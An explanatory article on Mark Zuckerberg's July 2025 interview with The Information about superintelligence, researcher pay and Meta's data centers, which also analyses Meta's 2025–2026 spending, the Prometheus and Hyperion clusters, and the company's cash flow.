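# Mark Zuckerberg's July 2025 interview with The Information on superintelligence and Meta's data centers

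## How the interview came about and how it was published

On 14 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, gave a short interview to Jessica Lessin, the founder and editor-in-chief of the technology news site The Information. They talked about why Meta intended to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for artificial intelligence, and why it was competing so hard for a few dozen researchers. Zuckerberg answered that "superintelligence" might be only two or three years away and that Meta should act as if it were.

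Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook as a Harvard student in 2004. It grew into Meta, which also owns Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all its money from advertising. Lessin, another Harvard graduate, covered technology for the *Wall Street Journal* before she started The Information in 2013. In a *New York Times* profile of her, Edmund Lee (2020) described a site that charged $399 a year and became known for scoops about the industry's misdeeds. Its 2017 report on sexual harassment allegations against one venture capitalist led to the collapse of his firm. Most of the site's readers work in technology or business, according to Axios' *The Information launches new video product called TITV* (2025), so Zuckerberg's audience probably included investors, rivals and people he hoped to hire.

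Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Zuckerberg used the word throughout the interview but never gave a measurable definition, so it is hard to say exactly what would fulfill his forecast. Compute is the processing capacity a company uses to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips originally made for computer graphics that perform many simple calculations at once. To train a large model, engineers network thousands of GPUs into a cluster so that they all work on one job. Companies now describe their largest clusters by the electricity they draw, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. They measure it in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

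### From Llama 4 to a new laboratory

Until 2025 Meta's reputation in AI rested on Llama, a family of language models that anyone could download. In April of that year it released Llama 4 to a poor reception, and many developers found the models weaker than Meta's published test results had suggested. Meta had also advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a public site where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots, but it had earned that ranking with a variant tuned for conversation, not the model it released. Tangermann, in *Interview With Mark Zuckerberg Crashes and Burns*, recalled the heavy criticism of Meta's misleading claims and described the company as struggling to keep up with Google and OpenAI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Meta’s AI Relativity Theory*, called Llama 4 "the model that launched a thousand hackquihires", using a slang term for deals in which a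 large company hires a start-up's leaders, and often takes a stake or a license, without buying the whole business.

In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels data that other companies use to train their models. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to work for Meta.

On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that Meta was combining its AI research and model development in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang became its head, with the title of chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, joined to lead product work. The memo also listed eleven newly hired researchers, most from OpenAI and others from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When Lessin interviewed Zuckerberg, the division was two weeks old and had released nothing.

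By then the press was more interested in the researchers' pay than in their work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put the typical offer at $200 million over four years, a hundred times what the recruits' peers earned, and said some OpenAI leaders had turned down offers of a billion dollars. Tangermann mentioned a reported offer of more than $200 million to Ruoming Pang, a former AI executive at Apple, and 404 Media's *Saving the Lost Silent Zuckerberg Interview With the Amazing Power of AI* mentioned reported packages of up to $300 million.

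These numbers do not all measure the same thing. A signing bonus is a single payment, while a package of $200 million over four years comes to $50 million a year, and the recruit normally has to stay all four years to collect the full amount. The figures also did not come from published contracts. When Lessin asked about packages of $100 million or $200 million, Zuckerberg replied that many of the reported specifics "aren't accurate by themselves", but he gave no figure of his own. He did not deny that the sums were very large, and he argued that they were small compared with the cost of the data centers.

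### A debut without sound

Lessin's interview was the main attraction in the first episode of TITV, The Information's new live video show. Axios reported beforehand that reporter Akash Pasricha would host the show, that Amazon Web Services would sponsor the launch, and that it would stream on YouTube, X and The Information's site from 1 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 14 July. That morning, Zuckerberg had announced Meta's next data centers in a post on Threads, the company's text-based social network.

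The show had sound problems from the start. Lachlan Cartwright of the newsletter Breaker, quoted at length in Roush's *The Information’s new show flops* (2025), described Pasricha stalling for time because an earlier guest, one of The Information's own reporters, could not hear him. About forty minutes in, Pasricha handed over to Lessin. Viewers saw her and Zuckerberg talking but heard nothing. 404 Media timed the silence at one minute and fifty seconds, while Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg Interview Derailed After His Audio Doesn’t Work* put it at two to three minutes. Pasricha then broke in, apologized and ended the episode before the chief executive of the health company Hinge Health could appear as planned. TITV was still running as a daily live show in September 2026, when The Information announced a second program, according to Axios' *The Information bets bigger on video with new AI show*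 (2026).

The interview took place on Monday, 14 July. The Information published the video and a transcript the next day, which has caused some confusion over the date. The Information dated its page for the episode 15 July, and *Meta’s Plan is to ‘Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone’* (Shein, 2025) placed the interview on Tuesday the 15th. But the audience watched the interview on Monday, and Lessin's first question referred to the data-center news of "this morning", which was the morning of Zuckerberg's post.

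Lessin (2025) introduced the transcript in *Inside Zuckerberg's AI Playbook* with a few paragraphs. She wrote that she had expected to hear about supercomputers and recruiting but came away more interested in two "doctrines": Zuckerberg's idea of a personal superintelligence for everyone, and his thinking about how to deploy capital.

404 Media began an experiment as a joke that became a useful check on the opening of that transcript. Before it had any sound, it tried to recover the lost words from the silent video with AI. Meta's chatbot declined the task. ChatGPT, given a few dozen still frames, produced a question that Lessin had not asked, about whether a new Llama model was more powerful than the last. A specialized lip-reading program did much better. Its output was partly garbled, but it included the phrase "early glimpses of self-improvement" and the aim of giving personal superintelligence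 to everyone in the world. The Information later sent 404 Media several clips with sound and the real transcript, and both phrases were there, in the same order. The printed opening therefore matches the conversation that viewers saw on Monday, and there is no sign that The Information replaced it with a second, tidier take.

The lip-reading covered only those first two minutes. For the rest, other outlets' quotations match the transcript in substance but differ in small words. For instance, AI News quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the most compute per researcher "is a strategic advantage", while Lessin's text has "is definitely a strategic advantage". These differences do not change his meaning, but they are a reason not to base an argument on a single adverb.

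### What Lessin asked

Siegler called the conversation a "brief chat". The whole transcript comes to fewer than 3,000 words, and none of Lessin's questions were about safety. She began by asking why Meta had taken its stake in Scale AI and gone on a hiring blitz, and why it had done so now. She then asked whether Zuckerberg had felt behind after Llama 4, whether the reports of $100 million and $200 million pay packages were accurate, and how he thought about the price of talent. Next she asked how Meta's opportunity compared with that of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, which have large businesses selling to companies, and whether she was right to imagine a superintelligent companion in a pair of Meta glasses. After remarking that Zuckerberg had to go, she asked how he chose the names of his data centers and, without waiting for a reply, whether there was a limit to what he would spend on them.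 He answered only the question about spending. Her last two questions were whether Meta had an edge over rivals because it could pay from its own funds while they still had to raise the money, and whether Zuckerberg, who had hired so many of Altman's people, had run into Altman at the Sun Valley conference the week before.

### The undisclosed friendship

On 15 July the media reporter Oliver Darcy (2025), in *The Information Gap*, wrote that people in the trade were troubled not only by the technical failure but also because Lessin had not told her audience that she and Zuckerberg are friends. One prominent technology reporter told Darcy that an interviewer who regularly goes on vacation with a subject should say so at the start, so that readers can take it into account when they consider which questions were asked and which were not. The *New York Post* took up the complaint, reporting that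 neither the interview nor the website disclosed the friendship and that some media insiders thought Lessin should have given the assignment to another reporter (quoted in Roush, 2025, *The Information’s Lessin criticized for not disclosing Zuckerberg friendship*).

Lessin's husband, Sam Lessin, was at Harvard with Zuckerberg. He sold his start-up to Facebook in 2010 and was a vice president at the company until 2014, according to The Information's *Sam Lessin* profile page. Lee reported that the two couples had attended each other's weddings and that Zuckerberg had come to The Information's launch party. The biographical note beneath the transcript covers Lessin's career at the *Journal* and The Information but doesn't mention these ties to Zuckerberg.

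Roush's account of the dispute includes no reply from Lessin, but she had faced the same complaint before. In 2016 she wrote an opinion piece for the *New York Times* arguing that Facebook should not fact-check the news. The paper told readers only that her husband had worked at Facebook "for a brief period". iMediaEthics reported that Liz Spayd, then the paper's public editor, called the disclosure half-hearted because Sam Lessin had been one of a handful of executives who answered directly to Zuckerberg. Gizmodo's *This New York Times Facebook Op-Ed Is a Joke* quoted Lessin's response from Spayd's column. She said that she believed in such disclosures and would have included whatever wording the editors asked for, and that her site had often written critically about Facebook. Four years later she told Lee that she was "very careful to draw lines" around her personal life. In Lee's view,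 The Information had published tough stories on Facebook but had until then taken only smaller swipes at the company.

Lessin could have disclosed her friendship with Zuckerberg in a single sentence, and by her own account in 2016 she had no objection to a disclosure. Without one, viewers who came to the new YouTube show from outside media circles had no way of knowing about the friendship. In her defense, the *Post* acknowledged that most media circles knew of it, and she raised the two most awkward subjects of the summer, Llama 4 and the pay packages, within her first three questions. The obvious alternative was to have a staff reporter conduct the interview, as Matthew Olson did for The Information in 2021, when Facebook renamed itself Meta and Zuckerberg gave four interviews (Wright, 2021, *Meta Access*).

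None of this casts doubt on the transcript as a record of what Zuckerberg said, since he said it on video and repeated much of it elsewhere that month. The friendship matters more to what he was not pressed to say. When he called the reported pay figures inaccurate, Lessin did not ask which ones were wrong or by how much. When she asked about a limit on spending and he gave no number, she moved on. A stranger with the same few minutes might also have let both answers pass, so friendship alone may not explain this. Still, the interview is good evidence of the case Zuckerberg wanted to make in July 2025, but it gives little indication of how well that case would have stood up to a hostile questioner.

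## What Zuckerberg argued in the interview and in his other statements that July

Zuckerberg's short answers to Lessin's questions fit together as one argument. He argued that AI has begun to improve AI systems, so superintelligence may be close. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and Meta should prepare for it to come early by spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. A small team can make the best use of that compute, so Meta can pay each member a fortune and still spend far more on chips. Each member also gets more compute than a rival could offer, which helps Meta recruit the best people. He had made parts of this case on Threads that morning, and he added to it on 30 July in an open letter and on a call with investors.

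### The signs of self-improvement

Zuckerberg told Lessin that the most exciting thing about 2025 was "early glimpses of self-improvement with the models", which put superintelligence "in sight". Self-improvement matters because an AI that is good at AI research could help build a successor that is even better at it, and progress would then depend less on how fast people work. On the investor call, transcribed in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he argued that a lab cannot build something fundamentally smarter than people only by teaching it what people know, so the system needs a way to improve itself.

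Zuckerberg described the example behind these remarks in a September 2025 interview with the Access podcast, which the journalist Alex Heath excerpted in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. He said a team at Facebook had used a version of Llama 4 to make an autonomous agent, a program that carries out a task without step-by-step instructions. The agent made several changes to Facebook's algorithm of the kind that would earn a mid-level engineer a promotion. He added that such changes were still a small percentage of all the improvements to Facebook and Instagram.

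If his account is right, the agent did useful engineering work, but it improved the Facebook algorithm, not Llama. Zuckerberg nonetheless wrote in his 30 July letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, of "our AI systems improving themselves", which he called slow but "undeniable". For progress to compound, an agent would have to speed up the development of its own successor, and he gave no example of that. The Facebook agent is therefore weak evidence that superintelligence was near.

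### A bet on two to three years

Zuckerberg told Lessin that people in the industry were debating whether superintelligence would take three, five or seven years, and that he didn't think anyone knew. He proposed that Meta should "bet and act as if" it would arrive within two to three years, which would be between July 2027 and July 2028. This was a planning assumption rather than a forecast, and he said only that he believed there was "a shot at that".

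Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's July call that "the fastest assumptions" had best predicted what happened at each step so far. That is a fair reason to distrust slow forecasts, but past speed can't be used to predict the date of an event that nobody can recognize. He defined superintelligence on the call as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", which is stricter than the usual meaning, and he gave no test for it. When an analyst asked which markers would show progress, he named the quality of Meta's researchers and models and the rate at which its other AI systems improved, but a company could do well on all of these for years without having superintelligence.

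In the letter, Zuckerberg looked further ahead, writing that "the rest of this decade" would probably decide which path the technology took. The two statements are compatible, since a company can prepare for 2027 while thinking 2030 quite possible. In November 2026, eight months before the start of Zuckerberg's window, Meta's AI chief described superintelligence as still to come and called the next year critical, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

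### Hundreds of billions for compute

In a Threads post on 14 July, Zuckerberg promised to invest "hundreds of billions of dollars into compute to build superintelligence" and wrote that Meta had "the capital from our business to do this", as quoted in TelecomTalk's *Meta to Invest Hundreds of Billions to Build AI Data Centers* (2025). He said the first large cluster, Prometheus, would come online in 2026, and cited a SemiAnalysis report that Meta was on track to be the first AI lab with a cluster of more than a gigawatt. Another, Hyperion, would grow to 5 gigawatts over several years, and New India Abroad's *Meta's Zuckerberg pledges hundreds of billions for AI data centers* (2025) quoted him as saying that Meta was building several more. He told Lessin that he expected Meta to have the largest compute fleet of any company.

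He did not give dates or a total for the spending, but Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, shared forecasts on the July call. She expected capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, about $30 billion more than the year before. She expected similar growth in dollars in 2026, which would bring the annual figure to about $100 billion. She also said that generative AI, which produces text and images, would not contribute much revenue in either year.

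### A small team and its pay

Zuckerberg wanted "50 or 70 or whatever it is, top researchers". He said the work called for the smallest group of people "who can fit the whole thing in their head". On the July call he contrasted this with Instagram, Facebook and the advertising system, where hundreds or thousands of people can work productively because each can test a change without understanding the whole. He also wanted few layers of management. He told Heath that researchers who become managers soon start to lose their technical skills.

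A small team also made the pay easier to defend. Zuckerberg told Lessin that the amount Meta spent on recruits was "still quite small compared to the overall investment". The packages she had asked about, $100 million to $200 million, allow a rough check:

- 50 people at $100 million each would cost $5 billion.
- 70 people at $200 million each would cost $14 billion.
- Against $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, that is 2.5% to 7%.

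The result is similar on an annual basis. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* (2025) describes offers that ran over four years. Spread over that period, the same packages would cost $1.25 billion to $3.5 billion a year, or about 2% to 5% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2025. These figures are only illustrative, because Zuckerberg said that many of the reported specifics were inaccurate. But the reports would have to be far off to overturn his point, since 70 people would each have to receive nearly $2.9 billion for their total pay to equal $200 billion.

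The team's pay could be small relative to spending on compute and still be a waste, so the argument also needs Siegler's point that there is no reason to buy all that compute without people who can get the most out of it. On the highest figures, a $14 billion team is worth its cost if it gets 7% more value from $200 billion of compute than a team of ordinary cost would. That seems achievable for a company whose last big model had disappointed developers. Even so, Li told investors that employee compensation, particularly for technical hires, would be the second-largest source of growth in Meta's expenses in 2026, after infrastructure.

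Zuckerberg thought the press had overlooked another attraction of the job. He told Lessin that recruits to other parts of the company used to ask how large their responsibilities would be, while the AI researchers wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most GPUs. In his Threads post, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Meta to invest ‘hundreds of billions’ in new multi-gigawatt AI data centers* (2025), he promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Meta meant to raise that ratio by both buying more chips and hiring fewer people. The Information noted in its column on the interview that a shortage of Nvidia chips sometimes held back firms such as OpenAI. Zuckerberg also offered recruits a fresh start, repeating a saying that people build their first house for an enemy, the second for a friend and only the third for themselves.

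### Turning advertising money into better AI

When Lessin asked whether there was a limit to his spending, Zuckerberg said it would depend on the technology and the results. He cited reinforcement learning as his reason for thinking that money could buy an advantage. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The task might be a math problem with a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests. Since the model produces its own attempts, developers depend less on human-written examples, and a company with more chips can run more attempts. Zuckerberg said this could "convert very large amounts of capital into a better and better service", perhaps better than that of "less well-funded or less bold competitors".

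Later research supports part of this. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes how a language model's success rate on test problems changes as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. The curve flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Three numbers define it: the ceiling, how efficiently added compute raises the score, and the amount of compute at the midpoint of the climb. When fitted to the early stages of a 100,000 GPU-hour training run, the curve closely predicted the final result. A company can therefore estimate what buying more compute will achieve.

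The same researchers found that different training methods have different performance ceilings, and that some methods that look better with little compute do worse with a lot. Spending more on a method near its ceiling improves results very little, so a poorer lab with a better method can still get better results. Their largest run was also tiny by Meta's standards, since a cluster of 100,000 GPUs uses 100,000 GPU-hours in one hour. The findings support Zuckerberg's case for hiring the best researchers, who might find methods with higher ceilings, more than his case for outspending everyone.

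Zuckerberg was confident that Meta could keep paying for its data centers because of its advertising revenue. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta took in $47.5 billion, of which $46.6 billion came from ads on its apps. After $17 billion of capital expenditure, it still had free cash flow of $8.5 billion. Zuckerberg told Lessin that Meta could build its data centers "all funded from the cash flow of the company". OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money from investors. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that in the Access interview Zuckerberg called it an open question how long they could do so, because that depended partly on economic conditions they did not control. If they could no longer raise money and had to stop building, Meta could continue.

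Meta's cash gave it an advantage over start-ups, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon also had plenty, as Siegler pointed out. By 30 July, Li was already describing a plan that relied less on Meta's own money. Meta would finance "some large share" of the 2026 spending itself and was looking for partners to help develop data centers.

### Superintelligence for personal use

Zuckerberg told Lessin that other labs wanted to automate all economically productive work, or to build one central superintelligence and direct it at "grand problems", whereas Meta would give each person a superintelligence to use for their own aims. He thought some people would choose grand problems, but that most cared more about "relatively simpler things in their lives", such as relationships, culture, creativity and fun.

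He drew the contrast more sharply in the letter, where he wrote that others in the industry believed in automating all valuable work centrally, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". He countered that 200 years ago 90% of people farmed to survive, and that as technology freed them from that work, they spent more time on pursuits they had chosen. He argued that people had always made progress by following their own aspirations, so they should direct superintelligence themselves. He expected them to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting".

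Zuckerberg's plan differs from those of other labs in its products and in who directs them, though he acknowledged to Lessin that many of the underlying methods would be similar. The products would also suit Meta's existing business. On the July call he listed five commercial opportunities for its AI: better advertising, more engaging apps, messaging between businesses and customers, the Meta AI assistant, and devices. More than 3.4 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day, so he had good reason to think Meta could distribute a personal assistant widely. In August 2026 he argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that wide distribution would also be safer, because many people with their own AI agents could keep one another in check.

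The main device would be a pair of glasses, because glasses can see what the wearer sees, hear what the wearer hears and answer aloud. Zuckerberg told Lessin that most of his conversations leave him with about five things to follow up on, and that he is lucky if he gets to one. AI glasses could observe the conversation, with the wearer's permission, and either follow up later or supply information on the spot. Later models with displays would generate an interface in front of the wearer's eyes. He said that a person without AI glasses in the future would be at a "cognitive disadvantage", like someone today who needs vision correction and doesn't have it.

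### Safety and open source

Safety did not come up in the interview, and Zuckerberg discussed it only briefly in the letter. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". Open-sourcing a model, in the industry's loose sense, means letting anyone download, run and modify it, as Meta had done with Llama. The developer cannot recall the copies if the model later proves dangerous.

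Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read the line as a sign that Meta might retreat from open source. Zuckerberg had played down any such change on the investor call of 30 July, the day before Nolan's article. He said that his thinking had not "particularly changed", that Meta had never released everything and that it would continue to release leading models. But he also gave reasons for holding some back. He said that the largest models were becoming impractical for most outsiders to run, so releasing them might mainly help competitors, and that real superintelligence would raise different safety concerns. In his August 2026 essay he wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". This implies that Meta had stopped, so Nolan's reading was closer to what happened than Zuckerberg's assurance on the call.

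### When it makes sense to plan for the early date

Preparing for something unlikely can be sensible, as buying fire insurance is. Whether Meta should have built early depends on the chance *p* that superintelligence comes early, the loss *L* if it does and Meta is not ready, and the waste *W* if Meta builds early and superintelligence comes late. Assuming that building early prevents the loss, it is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*.

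If overspending would waste $200 billion and the chance of an early arrival is 50%, being late has to cost more than $200 billion to justify the spending. At 25% it has to cost more than $600 billion, and at 10% more than $1.8 trillion, about 25 years of Meta's profits at that quarter's rate. These are minimum figures, because Meta could build early and still lose to a lab with better models. "A shot at that" could describe any of these probabilities, so Zuckerberg needed to argue that being late would cost much more than overspending, and he did not make that argument to Lessin.

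Two months later, on Access, he said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be "very unfortunate", but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built for five, it would be out of position on what he expected to be the most important technology in history. Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, quoted his qualification that building too slowly was the greater risk "at least for a company like Meta". He thought it quite possible that AI investment would collapse, as investment in railroads and internet fiber had, but he did not think Meta's survival depended on AI. Earlier in 2025, in Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, he had similarly said that if AI was a bubble and took longer to pay off, that would be expensive but not the end of the world.

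His best argument came in October, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said that if superintelligence arrived late, Meta would use the spare compute to improve its recommendations and advertising, which could profitably use much more than they had. It might also sell capacity to other companies, which asked for it almost every week. In the worst case, Meta would have "prebuilt for a couple of years", taken some loss on depreciation and slowed construction until it needed everything it had built. *W* is therefore much smaller than the total spent. If Meta could recover three quarters of a $200 billion overspend, the waste would be $50 billion, and a 10% chance of early arrival would justify the bet as long as being late would cost Meta more than $450 billion.

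There was evidence for this. Meta credited improvements to one of its AI advertising models with about 5% more ad conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers pay for) on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025. Li had also told investors in July that Meta could hold off on servers, the largest part of the cost, until it needed them, although buildings and networks had to come first. But gains from existing compute do not prove that the next $100 billion would earn as much. Spare servers also lose value while idle, and Li expected short-lived assets to make up a growing share of the spending.

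Zuckerberg was nervous about the commitment, by his own later account. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new models, and that he asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026) treated this as an admission, but uncertainty had been part of the argument from the start. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports a more telling warning from Meta's chief financial officer that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", which sounds much worse than some depreciation and a pause in construction.

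Zuckerberg said much less about why being late would be so damaging. Even if the technology is the most important in history, as he said, a company two years behind might still catch up. In his August 2026 essay he wrote that competitors copy innovations "within months", which suggests that it could. He concluded instead that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced model. But if users switch that readily to the best model, they could also switch back to Meta once it caught up.

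## Whether Meta could build the data centers and pay for them from its own cash

Preparing for an early arrival of superintelligence only made sense if Meta could build data centers much faster than usual and keep paying for them. Zuckerberg told Lessin Meta could do both. He also expected Meta's compute fleet to become the largest of any company, and said the construction was good for people living nearby.

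### Tents in Ohio

A conventional data center is a heavy concrete building with backup generators that keep the servers running through a power cut. Zuckerberg did not want his teams to "take four years to build these concrete buildings", so Meta began putting GPUs in weatherproof tents, which he called hurricane-proof. SemiAnalysis had explained on 11 July 2025 that this saves time because the structures are very light, the power and cooling equipment arrives in prefabricated modules, and Meta leaves out the diesel generators. The design is less reliable, and SemiAnalysis thought Meta might have to shut down some work on the hottest summer days. Such shutdowns matter less for training a model than for running Instagram, because engineers save a model's progress at intervals and can restart from the last save.

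Meta used the tents at Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio. SemiAnalysis described a 1-gigawatt project that combined Meta's own buildings with leased ones, plus two 200-megawatt gas plants on the site because the local grid could not supply enough power. Zuckerberg cited this report when he wrote that Meta was on track to be the first AI lab above a gigawatt. Siegler wondered how building with tents would compare with Elon Musk's pace. Musk's company xAI had built its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days, according to OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*.

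Fifteen months later, *Inside Prometheus*, by Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), reported that the first phase of the Prometheus cluster was complete. It held hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings, and Meta planned to reach about one million. Meta had already used the cluster to train Muse Wonder, its first frontier model. The cluster did useful work more than 85% of the time during the initial, most data-heavy stage of training, and more than 90% of the time during reinforcement learning.

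Those percentages are harder to achieve than they seem because a fault in one machine can stop the whole job. Lee and colleagues counted one interruption for every 47,000 GPU-hours, which a job on 100,000 GPUs uses in 28 minutes. They later improved the figure to 54,000, but at that rate a job on a million GPUs would stop about every three minutes. Meta would need rarer faults or much faster recoveries to use the full cluster as efficiently.

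The company's account gives no current power figure. The best source for one is Epoch AI, a research group that estimates data center size from satellite and drone images, permits and company documents. It mainly measures IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware only. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts the site at 368 megawatts in January 2026 and 471 on 31 August. Epoch AI's latest ranking lists 676 megawatts, the level it had projected for the end of November, when it expected both gas plants to be fully running. Data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so the hardware probably draws about 400 to 540 megawatts.

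Prometheus was therefore not the first to reach a gigawatt. On 6 November 2026, New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, was the only site above a gigawatt of IT power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Musk's Colossus 2 was at 946 megawatts and has since passed New Carlisle. SemiAnalysis also dropped its own forecast for Meta. Its later report, excerpted by OODA Loop, named Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data center. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth.

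Counting total power rather than IT power alone helps Meta a little. Cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50% to a site's IT power, which would put Prometheus between 810 megawatts and just over a gigawatt. But the same adjustment also raises its rivals' figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that Prometheus would pass a gigawatt of total power in May 2026, after both New Carlisle and Colossus 2. Epoch AI now projects that the site will reach a gigawatt of IT power in July 2028, a date it calls conservative.

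Power was a bigger obstacle than construction. Meta began clearing land for its northern group of tents around June 2025, and by January 2026 several had roofs. At the end of August the tents looked finished but were still idle because their gas plant wasn't ready, a delay of more than half a year. Musk's company had faced the same problem at Colossus 2 and put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

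Still, Zuckerberg kept the more modest promise that Prometheus would come online in 2026, and Epoch AI lists it among the sites that have at some point had the most computing capacity in the world. Epoch AI estimates that twelve of the tents account for 308 of the 676 megawatts, or about 26 megawatts each. Meta built quickly by the industry's old standards, but its closest competitors had also sped up.

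### How large Hyperion is, and how large the fleet

Meta's plan for Hyperion, its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has grown repeatedly since it was announced. In December 2024 the plan was for a $10 billion data center. By July 2025 it was for 2 gigawatts by 2030, with more to follow, according to ETCentric's *Meta Power Play Includes Data Centers of Up to 5 Gigawatts*. In October 2025 Meta put the development cost at $27 billion, and by July 2026 the project stood at 5 gigawatts and more than $50 billion.

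These sums do not all cover the same things. The $27 billion was for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, not chips. The later figure can't include all the chips either, because Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus will cost $38.7 billion at 1,022 megawatts, and at that rate a 5-gigawatt site would cost close to $190 billion. Most of the spending on Hyperion would therefore come after the buildings, and Meta could still cancel or delay much of it.

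Hyperion is also some way from 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI projects 1,632 megawatts of IT power in 2028 from the construction it can track. SemiAnalysis had expected Hyperion to be the world's largest individual campus by the end of 2027, but three other sites now have larger projected capacities, the largest being a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin at 2,263 megawatts. Zuckerberg promised 5 gigawatts only "over several years", so it is too early to judge whether he was right.

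In the Threads post, quoted in ITPro's *Meta working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure*, Zuckerberg wrote that just one of the new clusters "covers a significant part of the footprint of Manhattan". That is true of Hyperion's site, which is about 3,200 acres and would cover a little over a fifth of Manhattan's roughly 14,500 acres. But most of the site is open land. The original design had 4 million square feet of buildings, which is about 92 acres, or less than 1% of Manhattan.

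The claim about the whole fleet is harder to check because companies do not publish complete inventories. Galileo Research (2026) compiled estimates of the capacity that AI developers owned or rented, crediting Epoch AI's data. It listed 6.0 gigawatts for Google DeepMind, 5.1 for Anthropic and 3.8 for Meta. Microsoft used 2.0 gigawatts for its own AI but owned about 6, most of which served its cloud customers. This May 2026 compilation is secondhand and the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the gap between Meta and Google is large.

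Gigawatts are also an imperfect measure of computing. By Epoch AI's estimates, Prometheus gets about 40% more computing capacity from each megawatt than New Carlisle does, because it uses newer Nvidia chips while New Carlisle uses Amazon's own. Such differences could narrow Meta's gap with some rivals, but they don't establish that it was ahead of any of them, and the estimates don't support calling its fleet the largest in 2026.

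Zuckerberg said "going to have" without giving a date, and his ambitions have since grown. In January 2026 he announced Meta Compute, a company-wide initiative to build tens of gigawatts of capacity by the end of the decade and, over time, hundreds. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks total about 20 gigawatts, including cooling. Meta would have to build roughly that much again while Google, Microsoft and Amazon added no capacity, which seems unlikely.

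### Whether the cash flow was enough

When Zuckerberg posted his plans on 14 July 2025, Meta's share price rose slightly. Investors had already known for weeks that Meta expected capital expenditure of $64 billion to $72 billion that year. On 30 October, after Meta said that spending would grow much faster in 2026, its shares fell 11% in a day. Investors doubted what they would get for the money more than they doubted Meta's ability to pay.

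Susan Li's remarks in July 2025 implied capital spending of about $100 billion for 2026. By October 2026 the forecast was $135 billion to $145 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), roughly double the 2025 figure and at least a third more than Li had implied.

The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the previous quarter and the third quarter of 2025. The revenue and second-quarter figures come from Meta's third-quarter (2026) and second-quarter (2026) releases, and the other figures come from Gerut. Operating cash flow for the two third quarters is free cash flow plus capital expenditure.

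| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $60.8 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $30.0 billion | $31.9 billion | $32.8 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $19.4 billion | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | 38% | 51% | 54% |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Meta's operations did not bring in enough cash to cover its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. A legal settlement may explain the shortfall. In August Meta had agreed to settle claims by US states over social media and teenagers' mental health, and Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that the company recorded a $9.89 billion expense in the quarter as a result. Without that charge, operating profit would have been $22.9 billion instead of $13 billion.

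The settlement accounts for the fall in profit but little of the cash shortfall. A company records an expected legal cost as soon as it can estimate it, but may pay much later. Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over a decade. Its operating cash flow was higher than in the previous quarter, so it had probably not yet paid most of the $10 billion charge. Free cash flow had also nearly disappeared in the second quarter, before the settlement. The data centers caused the shortfall, as capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion from a year earlier while operating cash flow rose by about $2.8 billion.

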